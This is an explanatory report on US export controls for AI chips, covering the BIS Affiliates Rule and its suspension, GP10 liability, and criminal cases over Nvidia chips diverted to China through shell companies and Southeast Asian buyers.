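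The rule also extended every listing to all foreign countries, so it covered the Malaysian sales office of a company listed under China. BIS applied the 50 percent test to its separate list of military end users and to certain people under Treasury sanctions. It did not apply the test to companies whose owner merely operates at a listed address, because one address may house hundreds of firms that use the same secretarial service. It also excluded American companies.

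An affiliate can ask the End-User Review Committee to exempt it by changing its owner's entry. BIS expected about 30 such requests a year from affiliates of Entity List companies, and each would need a unanimous vote.

### Two ownership chains

Suppose a distributor has orders for American-made server processors, well below the 3A090 limits, from two unlisted companies in Southeast Asia. A different Hong Kong holding company owns all or part of each. A Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List owns shares in both holding companies, and a listed research institute owns shares in one. BIS reviews license applications for exports to the chipmaker under a presumption of denial, and those for the institute case by case.

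| | Company in Malaysia | Company in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's share of the holding company | 30 percent | 49 percent |
| Institute's share of the holding company | 20 percent | None |
| Holding company's share of the buyer | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Listed parties' economic interest in the buyer | 25 percent | 49 percent |
| Does the Affiliates Rule apply? | Yes | No |

For the Malaysian company, the distributor adds the 30 and 20 percent stakes and finds that listed parties own half of the holding company. The holding company is therefore restricted, so its entire 50 percent stake in the buyer counts. The sale needs a licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse because the chipmaker is subject to the stricter licensing policy.

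Listed parties own 49 percent of the holding company, so the rule does not restrict it or its subsidiary, the Singapore company. The distributor still has to check further, because BIS treats a large minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a red flag. If the distributor finds no sign that the processors are going to the chipmaker, it can ship them.

The result looks odd, because the listed parties would receive 49 percent of the Singapore company's profits and only 25 percent of the Malaysian company's. This happens because the rule checks whether ownership reaches 50 percent at each level instead of multiplying the percentages. A customer's status can also change suddenly. If the research institute bought 1 percent of the Singapore company's holding company, the next shipment would need a licence, and nobody would have to tell the distributor about the purchase.

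### Would it have covered Inspur and Aivres?

If the Affiliates Rule had existed when Inspur Group was listed in March 2023, it would have immediately covered every foreign subsidiary in which the group owned at least half, and BIS would not have needed two more years to cover them.

The 50 percent rule might still have missed an important part of the group. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. A shareholder with a third of the votes can often control a company if the other shares are widely spread, but the rule is based on ownership, and signs of control are only red flags. Unless other listed parties held another sixth or more, the rule would not have covered the parent until BIS listed it by name. Once BIS lists a company, the size of Inspur's stake in it no longer matters, and the rule extends to any business the listed company owns at least half of.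 BIS therefore still needs to name companies individually, even with an ownership rule.

Aivres would have been outside the rule in any case, because it is American. This exclusion is consistent with export controls, which usually apply when something leaves the country. It also allows a listed Chinese group's subsidiary in California to buy advanced chips as a domestic customer and then export them under its own name. Those exports need a licence only if the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires one. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia have required a licence since 19 November 2026. The same sale would therefore now need a licence from BIS.

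Aivres is not the only Chinese-owned customer of this kind. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) also investigated RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, gives the details:

- RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen.
- RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and Nvidia's filings count its purchases as domestic sales.
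- In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

The US government has not accused RiCloud of wrongdoing. Even without the exclusion for American companies, the Affiliates Rule could apply to RiCloud only if one of its owners was on a list, because having a Chinese parent does not by itself trigger the rule.

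Aivres, meanwhile, remains an "elite" partner of Nvidia, the highest tier in its programme.

### The suspension

In April 2025, China imposed export controls on certain rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China sharply widened those controls in October, the month after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea soon afterwards and reached a wide-ranging deal. China suspended the new rare earth controls, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

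BIS announced its side of the agreement, a suspension of the rule, in the Federal Register (2025) without mentioning the agreement itself. The suspension began on 10 November 2025, 42 days after the rule took effect, and BIS scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

Shortly before that date, on 5 November, BIS filed an extension of its suspension. It gave no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connected the extension with the truce. Four days later, while the two sides negotiated a broader deal, China extended its own suspension, which also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). Both suspensions now run to 10 January 2027. The matching dates are good evidence that the two governments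 regard the measures as a trade.

A related Chinese concession runs slightly longer. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China said on 24 November it would keep its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony products to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December.

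For now, the legally distinct test applies again. If a supplier lawfully ships processors to an unlisted subsidiary in December 2026 and the 50 percent rule returns in January, the earlier delivery does not become a violation, and GP10 does not apply to those processors. Spare parts or further orders sent after the rule returns would need a licence.

The truce may also have slowed the listing of Chinese companies, but this is less certain. The earlier truce, agreed in Geneva in May 2025, did not stop the listings. BIS listed Shanghai Fudan that September, then issued the Affiliates Rule, and added 26 more entities on 8 October. After the November 2025 agreement, BIS listed Megaspeed and imposed the new licence requirements on five countries in November 2026. Those actions rule out a complete freeze on new controls, but they are weak evidence about the pace of ordinary listings, and Megaspeed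 is a Singapore company. Even a fall in the number of Chinese additions would be hard to interpret, because BIS lists companies in batches and may spend months preparing each batch.

### Is the rule worth restoring?

BIS justifies the Affiliates Rule by arguing that a listed firm can register a new subsidiary much faster than BIS can discover it, gather evidence, obtain a committee vote and publish an entry. BIS took three rounds to name Huawei's affiliates, and Huawei could have set up more. Under the rule, a new majority-owned subsidiary has the same status as its parent as soon as it exists, so creating one brings no advantage.

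The Affiliates Rule adds less control over advanced AI chips than over most other goods, because a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company already needs a licence for chips above the 3A090 limits, whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. The rule adds more control over ordinary processors, network equipment, and chips just below the limits, which make up the rest of a data centre. Through footnote 4, it can also cover less powerful chips made outside the United States. These goods are useful to a company building AI systems, but controlling them does not replace controlling the most powerful chips.

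A seller's main difficulty is finding out who owns its customers. Before the rule, an exporter could check a customer's name against the Consolidated Screening List, a free government database. BIS acknowledges that under the rule this database no longer names every company to which exports require a licence, and that ownership information is scarce for private companies and in some jurisdictions. Commercial firms sell ownership data, which banks and large exporters already use to comply with Treasury sanctions. A small distributor of electronic parts may never have needed this data, but it would be strictly liable for an unlicensed sale even if a listed company had deliberately hidden the chain of ownership linking it to the buyer.

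Another problem is that, with so many large groups on the Entity List, the rule probably covered thousands of affiliates, most of which BIS had never examined. Some would be ordinary businesses, such as a factory owned equally by a listed Chinese company and a German manufacturer. BIS recognised this and issued a temporary licence for joint ventures with partners from the United States and other countries, mostly allies, but the licence was due to expire around the end of November 2025.

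BIS estimated that suspending the rule would save only 245 licence applications in a year. If the rule covered thousands of companies, then probably either most of them buy little that is subject to the EAR, or BIS expected sellers to drop them as customers instead of applying for licences. In the second case, the estimate leaves out most of the cost, which would be lost sales and the work of researching owners.

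Chinese retaliation mattered more than either of these. The timing of events in autumn 2025 is consistent with China widening its rare earth controls in response to the rule, although it had begun controlling rare earths months earlier and had other grievances. The United States then gave up the rule to get the controls suspended. Supporters of the deal can argue that access to rare earths was worth more to American industry, including defence manufacturers, than a faster way of restricting subsidiaries.

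But the bargain weakens the Entity List. BIS had justified the rule by finding that the old test was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security or foreign policy interests. Six weeks later it brought the old test back without saying that the danger had passed. China has reason to conclude that it can bargain over controls that BIS presents as security measures, and exporters have reason to delay paying for ownership checks that they may not need after the next summit. If the rule lapses and returns every few months, it could do little to protect those interests even though exporters would still bear much of the expense of complying.

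BIS could reduce the burden of restoring the rule by publishing the affiliates it already knows about. It has said it may issue guidance on particular companies, as the Treasury does. A seller would still be responsible for companies not on the published list, but a small distributor could at least avoid those on it, and a company wrongly included would learn of its status and could object. BIS should also decide on the ownership threshold, on which it asked for comments. A 25 percent threshold would have covered a company one-third owned by Inspur, but also many more firms in which a listed party is merely an investor. Neither of BIS's suspension notices considered the comments it had received.

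### Buyers with no ownership tie

An ownership threshold, however low, does not cover a reseller in which the listed company has no stake. The Indonesian telecommunications company is an example from an apparently open transaction. More secretive buyers can use a front company whose shareholders have no connection to the final customer beyond the payment for the goods.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that tracks sanctions violations, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials. These quantities are tiny compared with Aivres's reported exports, and they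 include only the shipments C4ADS could identify. But they show that buyers were obtaining chips through trading relationships, which an ownership check is not designed to detect.

BIS can still list an unrelated company for its own conduct. In the same notice that added Inspur's subsidiaries, BIS listed Nettrix and three other firms for helping to develop Chinese supercomputers and supplying manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a server maker it had listed almost six years earlier, in 2019. BIS cited no shareholding when it listed the four firms.

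## Resellers and front companies in the American prosecutions

In late 2025 the US Justice Department announced two groups of criminal cases over Nvidia chips that people bought in the United States and sent, or tried to send, to China. One group came from Tampa, Florida, and the other, which prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper, came from the Houston, Texas, area. In each, a small American company with no real business of its own bought chips for customers in China. Neither announcement mentions the Entity List or GP10.

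### Janford Realtor

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the indictment alleges that they used it to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China without a licence. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a Chinese student living in Tampa, and Brian Raymond, who allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Fortune (2025) reports that Ho, Li and Chen looked for customers in China and then ordered through Janford and a second American company.

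The indictment describes four shipments. The first two took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the third, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips, and the fourth, which contained 50 separate H200 chips. The route ran through Malaysia and Thailand, and the defendants allegedly lied about where the chips were going. They received more than $3.89 million in payments from China.

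The Justice Department credited Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS with the investigation but did not say what first alerted them. All four defendants faced charges of conspiracy, unlicensed export, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Ho and Raymond also faced counts of money laundering. Corvex, an AI computing company, withdrew its job offer to Raymond and told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged conduct.

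A Tampa man who had used the fake property office pleaded guilty to federal export violations on 8 December 2026 (Axelbank, 2026, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*).

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas scheme involved far more money. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu bought chips through his company, Hao Global, which the local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, described as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (quoted in Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). KEDT (2025) reports that more than $50 million came from companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics company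 in Hong Kong.

The Wire China used the court papers to reconstruct Hsu's purchases. He agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, which works out at about $23,000 a chip. The chips came on baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight of them. The papers describe two orders in detail:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 |
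|---|---|---|
| Order | 60 baseboards of H100 chips | 300 baseboards with 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips |
| Price | $10.8 million | $55.6 million |
| End user that Hsu declared | A company in the United States | An AI company in Thailand |
| Actual buyer | A company in Shenzhen | Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company |
| What happened | The chips flew from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong | BIS detained the chips in Atlanta when Hsu tried to export them |

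After the Atlanta detention, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. The complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company there, alleges that workers under Gong's direction replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, and that shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Investigators found five such shipments.

The network's largest setback began in early May 2025, when BIS agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later BIS sent an undercover agent, and soon afterwards its agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. A person with links to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the goods first.

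Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan organised the team of inspectors. Yuan is co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese data centre company. The inspectors visited on 27 May while agents watched on surveillance cameras, and the ransom arrived in a government-controlled bank account. The next day the smugglers came with three lorries to collect the chips, and BIS detained the goods.

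Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Ganjei called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export offence, but could receive a shorter sentence for cooperating, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty.

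A change in White House policy has complicated their trial. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. A Houston judge suggested that he would dismiss the case if prosecutors refused to give the defence internal White House records about the new policy, and in June 2026 he ordered them to hand the records over, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the demand on 15 June in an order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

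The new policy allowing sales of these chips did not retroactively license exports made without licences in 2024 and 2025. An H200 that was exported unlawfully still falls under GP10, even if Nvidia may now sell an identical chip to an approved customer in the same Chinese city. The defendants can fairly ask, however, how dangerous the chips were if the government later allowed their sale.

### The laws behind the charges

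The Florida indictment depends on the licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to China. That requirement applies to every Chinese buyer, so prosecutors did not have to show that any customer was on the Entity List. They only had to connect the defendants to exports that lacked a required licence and show that the defendants knew this. The allegations of fake contracts and false destinations help to prove knowledge, but the announcement lists no separate count of making false statements.

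The charge against Yuan rests on the same requirement. The Justice Department's (2025) complaint against him cites General Prohibition One, which bans exporting a controlled item to a country without the required licence, and the section of the EAR that sets licence requirements for regional stability. It does not cite GP10. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong cites only the general laws on conspiracy and smuggling.

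GP10 would probably have added little to the case against Yuan, although his alleged conduct appears to fit it very well. Prosecutors say he arranged an inspection of mislabelled chips, discussed giving the authorities false information about the customer, and agreed to direct the handling and storage of another shipment. GP10's list of prohibited acts includes "store" and "conceal". But a conspiracy charge already covers a person who helps with an unlawful export, and it carries the same maximum sentence of 20 years under the Export Control Reform Act. Prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness in either case.

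The smuggling law overlaps with GP10 too. It punishes people who knowingly send goods out of the United States illegally, or who buy, sell or hide the goods beforehand while knowing of the plan. Prosecutors therefore have several ways to charge an American supplier. GP10 adds liability for people who had no part in the export but deal in the chips afterward. Most of them are abroad, where American agents cannot easily arrest them.

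### Companies that were on no list

The Justice Department's two announcements do not identify any buyer, supplier or intermediary as a listed party. Janford Realtor and Hao Global could not have been on the list because both were American. BIS can take away an American company's export privileges, but only after it knows the company is a problem.

Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company, could have been added to the Entity List. According to The Wire China, it had existed since 2020, and one individual owned all of it on paper. Court documents and website records suggested that a Shenzhen logistics company actually controlled it. Even if the Affiliates Rule had existed then, a seller who relied on the ownership records would have found only the individual.

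If Fortune Global had been on the Entity List, a check of the names in Lenovo's paperwork would not have flagged the sale, because Hsu named a Thai company as the end user. The listing might still have stopped the payment. Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo two days later as a deposit. A bank that checked the sender's name against the Entity List would have had reason to ask what the payment was for. However, Hsu's other customers paid through intermediaries in several countries, and Fortune Global could have done the same.

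Timing also favours the smugglers. Anyone can register a company in Florida or Hong Kong online, usually within days. BIS took about three months to list Sophgo, even though that case was well publicised and had physical evidence. Hsu ordered the first baseboards in October 2024, and the logistics company collected them in November. If BIS had begun preparing a listing on the day of the order and worked as fast as it did on Sophgo, it would have finished after the chips had gone.

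### Listing diverters and their addresses

BIS has adapted the list by naming foreign companies for supplying others, as in some of its December 2024 listings. Because a listing needs no conviction, BIS could name a Hong Kong intermediary based on the evidence in a criminal complaint, years before a jury reached a verdict. A later section describes its listing of Megaspeed, a reseller in Singapore.

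BIS also began listing addresses. In June 2024 it added eight in Hong Kong that it connected with shell companies supplying Russia, and it added more in October 2025. A trader at a listed address who closes one company and registers another also has to move to avoid the restrictions.

Listing an address works best against people who cheaply create many companies from one place. A company can avoid the listing by moving to a new office, which costs little compared with a $55.6 million order, and innocent companies may share the old address. Listing addresses would not have stopped Hao Global, which dealt with its supplier from an address in Texas.

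### From a red flag to knowledge

BIS could not name every front company, so it also asked sellers to look for signs of one. On 13 May 2025, the day it issued its warning about Ascend chips, BIS published red flags for companies that sell advanced chips or servers containing them. Several concern the customer's history. One is that a buyer outside the United States and its close allies received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. BIS also told sellers to be wary of customers who would not say who would use the chips, and of data centres that could not confirm they had enough power, cooling and space for them.

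Ignoring a red flag is not an offence in itself. But if a seller goes ahead with a sale without finding an innocent explanation and the chips later turn up in China, BIS can treat the unresolved red flag as evidence that the seller had knowledge of the diversion.

FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Greg Kehoe, a US attorney in Florida, asked why a Tampa property company, Janford Realtor, was sending Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Thailand. A search of the government's lists would not have turned up the company, but the mismatch between its name and its order was an obvious red flag.

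Suppose that in December 2026 a six-month-old company in Texas orders 2,000 advanced chips for $50 million. It says the chips are for a data centre in Ohio.

1. **The distributor** learns that the company has no employees and that no such data centre exists. The sale is domestic, so it needs no export licence. But GP10 also covers selling an item that is going to be exported, if the seller knows that somebody intends a violation. If the distributor takes the money without asking for an explanation, BIS could argue that it knew.

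2. **The shipping company** receives crates of "computer parts" for delivery to Hong Kong and sees from the insurance form that each is worth $800,000. Carriers handle valuable goods every day, so the price proves little by itself. The forwarder's position is worse if it also has the original invoice, which describes the contents as Nvidia chips.

3. **The bank** has lent the company the purchase price and sees that a Hong Kong logistics firm is making the repayments. BIS reminded banks in October 2024 that GP10 applies to financing. A bank rarely sees the goods, however, and an unusual payment may have a lawful reason. BIS would have a stronger case if the bank had asked about the payments, received no answer and extended the loan.

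4. **The service firm** installs the chips in a data centre in Shenzhen. It can read the model numbers and knows what country it is in, so it should realise that somebody needed a licence. If nobody can produce one, connecting the machines would be risky even for a technician who has never heard of the company in Texas.

GP10 is more useful in this example than in the actual prosecutions because it can apply to companies that were never part of the plot. It can apply even if BIS has not listed the Texas company. But someone must have noticed signs of a violation, and a good forgery can prevent that.

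Hsu's purchases show how hard that is to judge afterwards. Lenovo's compliance team received false answers about the end users, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part. Lenovo described its dealings with Hsu as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had lied about his identity and his compliance with the rules. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether the company should have looked more closely, which is a reasonable question about a $160 million customer with almost no assets. Lenovo could not have followed the new red flags, which BIS published after Hsu had placed his orders, but BIS had already advised sellers to know their customers.

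Asking a customer more questions will not help much if the customer is willing to lie. A seller learns more from facts it can check independently, such as a company's filing date or the electricity supply to a building. These checks cost money and delay honest sales, especially for small buyers with short histories. They seem worth the cost for an order of tens of millions of dollars, but a distributor selling one workstation could reasonably do less.

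In a criminal case, prosecutors prefer evidence that the defendants knew the law. Fortune (2026) describes messages from another prosecution in which a defendant named Zheng allegedly told a partner, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and warned that the US government would notice an embargo violation. With such messages, prosecutors do not need to infer that knowledge from red flags.

### How many chips reach China

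The most recent total comes from Dennis, who added up four federal cases in November 2026 and arrived at about $974 million in diverted chips and servers and eleven people charged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five cases two days later. The dollar total combines amounts that measure different things:

- $510 million is the value of servers that allegedly reached China in a case involving staff of the server maker Supermicro.
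- $300 million is the full value of an alleged scheme by a California technology executive, whose arrest Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reported in October.
- $160 million is the value of Hsu's exports and attempted exports together.
- $3.89 million is the money that the Florida defendants received.

Some of these chips never left the United States, so the sum overstates what the four schemes delivered. It also omits schemes that have not been prosecuted. C4ADS traced a far smaller amount, $13.4 million, shipment by shipment.

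Researchers and journalists tried to measure more of the trade in 2025. In June, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from public reports of smuggling and other indirect evidence, and the range is wide because so little of the trade is visible. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals.

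Hsu's 7,000 chips, including those that BIS stopped, equal 5 percent of that median and 70 percent of the lowest figure. One shell company in Texas could hardly have accounted for most of the smuggling to China, which is a reason to doubt the bottom of the range, but a weak one because Hsu's orders ran into 2025 and the estimate covers only 2024. The court cases do not help in choosing between 100,000 and 300,000.

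Prosecutions are better evidence of how smuggling works than of how much there is. They establish the minimum number of chips that each proven scheme moved, and they provide prices, routes and dates that outsiders would otherwise have to guess. But the cases probably overrepresent schemes inside the United States, because American agents can watch a warehouse in New Jersey more easily than one in Malaysia. The number of cases could also rise because of more smuggling, more investigators or better luck.

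Luck played a part in the Texas case. The New Jersey seizure followed a tip, and some pallets bound for that warehouse came from a different vendor, in Massachusetts. Lennart Heim, the analyst who estimated Huawei's supply of TSMC dies, asked how many similar schemes there might be if this one could operate in a country with such active law enforcement. Grunewald thinks many smugglers are opportunists with a legitimate trading business who discover how profitable reselling chips is.

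Nvidia argues that smuggling cannot support serious AI development, because data centres are large, complex systems and the company does not repair restricted products. Heim thinks schemes of this size are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that developers of the most advanced models need, but that a research institute or a military user could run simulations on far fewer. Nvidia replies that China's armed forces have plenty of domestic chips. Even if that is true, a few thousand smuggled chips would be useful to a university or a smaller company.

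More tips would probably improve both enforcement and the estimates. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would give people a stronger incentive to report export violations, and Grunewald suggests paying them a share of the penalty. BIS would need enough staff to follow up on the tips, and it has been losing employees steadily since the start of 2025.

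## Servers sent on through Southeast Asia

Janford Realtor in Tampa and Hao Global in Texas had to hide an export to China from the day they placed an order. Buyers in Singapore or Malaysia had an easier task because, until November 2026, they could usually import the same chips without an American licence if they had no Chinese parent company. Prosecutors in Singapore and New York have each brought a case against people who allegedly used such buyers to obtain servers for somebody else.

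### Singapore's fraud charges

After an anonymous tip, Singapore's police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and charged three men with fraud the next day. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records the home affairs minister's account that the American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, but thought they might contain Nvidia chips. Ten days after the media conference, prosecutors put the value of the transactions at $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

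The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the allegations in more detail. Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim were senior officers of the Aperia group, which sells computing services. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The fourth defendant, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life and allegedly told Supermicro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out.

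Police also barred the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars. They say Wei bought it partly with 38 million dollars from the fraud.

Some of the servers apparently changed hands again inside Singapore. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. That brought the total to five people and six companies.

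Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). The court had not reached a verdict by mid-November. Hess describes the case as being about rerouting servers to China, but the charges published by police concern only the false end user, and nobody has publicly established where the servers are now.

### The Supermicro indictment

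The New York case involves much larger sums, and prosecutors say the servers did reach China. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed charges against three men connected with Supermicro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

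The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. Supermicro delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
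4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a figure on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the purchases, went to China. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. The rush in those weeks may be explained by the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to require licences for sales to Southeast Asia from 15 May. BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May.

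Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

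For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker unpacked some of these replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and repacked them. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also lied to the Commerce officer about the servers, according to the charges reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), though whether the officer believed him is not public.

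Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer learned that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might help the defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

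Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the men had deceived the company too, and its independent directors opened an investigation.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced new charges in the case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They accuse a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers while working on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS had listed a few weeks earlier, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) identifies the executive as Shuwei Shao.

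### When a lawful sale becomes a violation

When both cases took place, an American manufacturer could send a server with H100 chips to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia without a licence. Sending that server on to China was a re-export that needed one. Because the final destination is what counts, a manufacturer that knew the server would go on to China was exporting to China from the moment the server left the United States.

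The legality of the first sale depended on who had planned what, and when:

| Who plans to send the servers to China? | The sale to Malaysia | The manufacturer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Lawful without a licence | No violation |
| The buyer, after delivery | Lawful without a licence | Not liable for the sale, but may not service the servers once it learns of the re-export |
| The buyer, before ordering, in secret | Looks lawful to the manufacturer | BIS would look for red flags that the manufacturer ignored |
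| The buyer and the manufacturer's staff | An unlicensed export to China | The staff are liable, and possibly the company |

Even where BIS does not have to prove knowledge, it would have little reason to penalise a manufacturer that checked an unlisted Malaysian buyer and found nothing wrong, because the manufacturer did not make the later re-export and could not have predicted it. Most disputes of this kind are therefore about what the seller knew.

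Under American law, a company can generally be responsible for what its employees know and do in the course of their work, especially if they act partly for its benefit. Liaw was a director, and the sales brought Supermicro revenue. The company can argue that he was working against its compliance department, which tried to stop the shipments. A court could accept that the compliance staff were deceived and still find that the company, through Liaw, had knowledge.

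The Entity List did not stop these sales. Official accounts of the two cases do not identify any of the original buyers as being on the list at the time. Listing the Chinese customers would have made little difference, because their names were not on the orders.

Listing Company-1 would have been more useful. Supermicro would have needed a licence for every order from the company, whoever the stated end user was, and Liaw could not have avoided that requirement with a false lease. But BIS would have had to suspect the company in time, as with Sophgo. The brokers could also have replaced Company-1 with another buyer, although an unknown buyer would have had trouble explaining why it suddenly wanted hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers.

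GP10 could apply to many more people once the servers were on their way to China. The logistics company is not allowed to repack them if it knows where they are going. Even a warehouse worker who sets out replicas to hide that the real servers are gone might be helping to "conceal" those servers under the rule.

Suppose a data centre in Guangzhou asks the manufacturer for help with a broken server and gives its serial number. The manufacturer finds that it sold this server to a Malaysian company, with no licence for China. It now has good reason to think there has been a violation, and it risks committing one itself if it sends a technician or supplies a software fix. A local repair shop has no sales records and must judge by the chip model. An H200 is weaker evidence of a violation than a B200, because some customers in China may now be allowed to buy H200s.

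It is less clear whether GP10 applies to the servers in the Singapore case. If they are still in Malaysia and no Chinese company owns the data centre, there may have been no unlicensed re-export. BIS could instead rely on the EAR's ban on false statements that reach the US government through somebody else. A lie to Dell about the end user could be a violation if Dell repeated it in its export paperwork. In that case, anybody who then dealt in those servers knowing about the lie would risk violating GP10, wherever the servers were.

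### What Singapore and Malaysia can enforce

Neither country has a duty to enforce American export rules. Shanmugam told parliament in April 2026 that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). Singapore does expect companies to take other countries' controls into account, but a company that breaks an American rule without lying to anybody in Singapore has probably committed no offence there.

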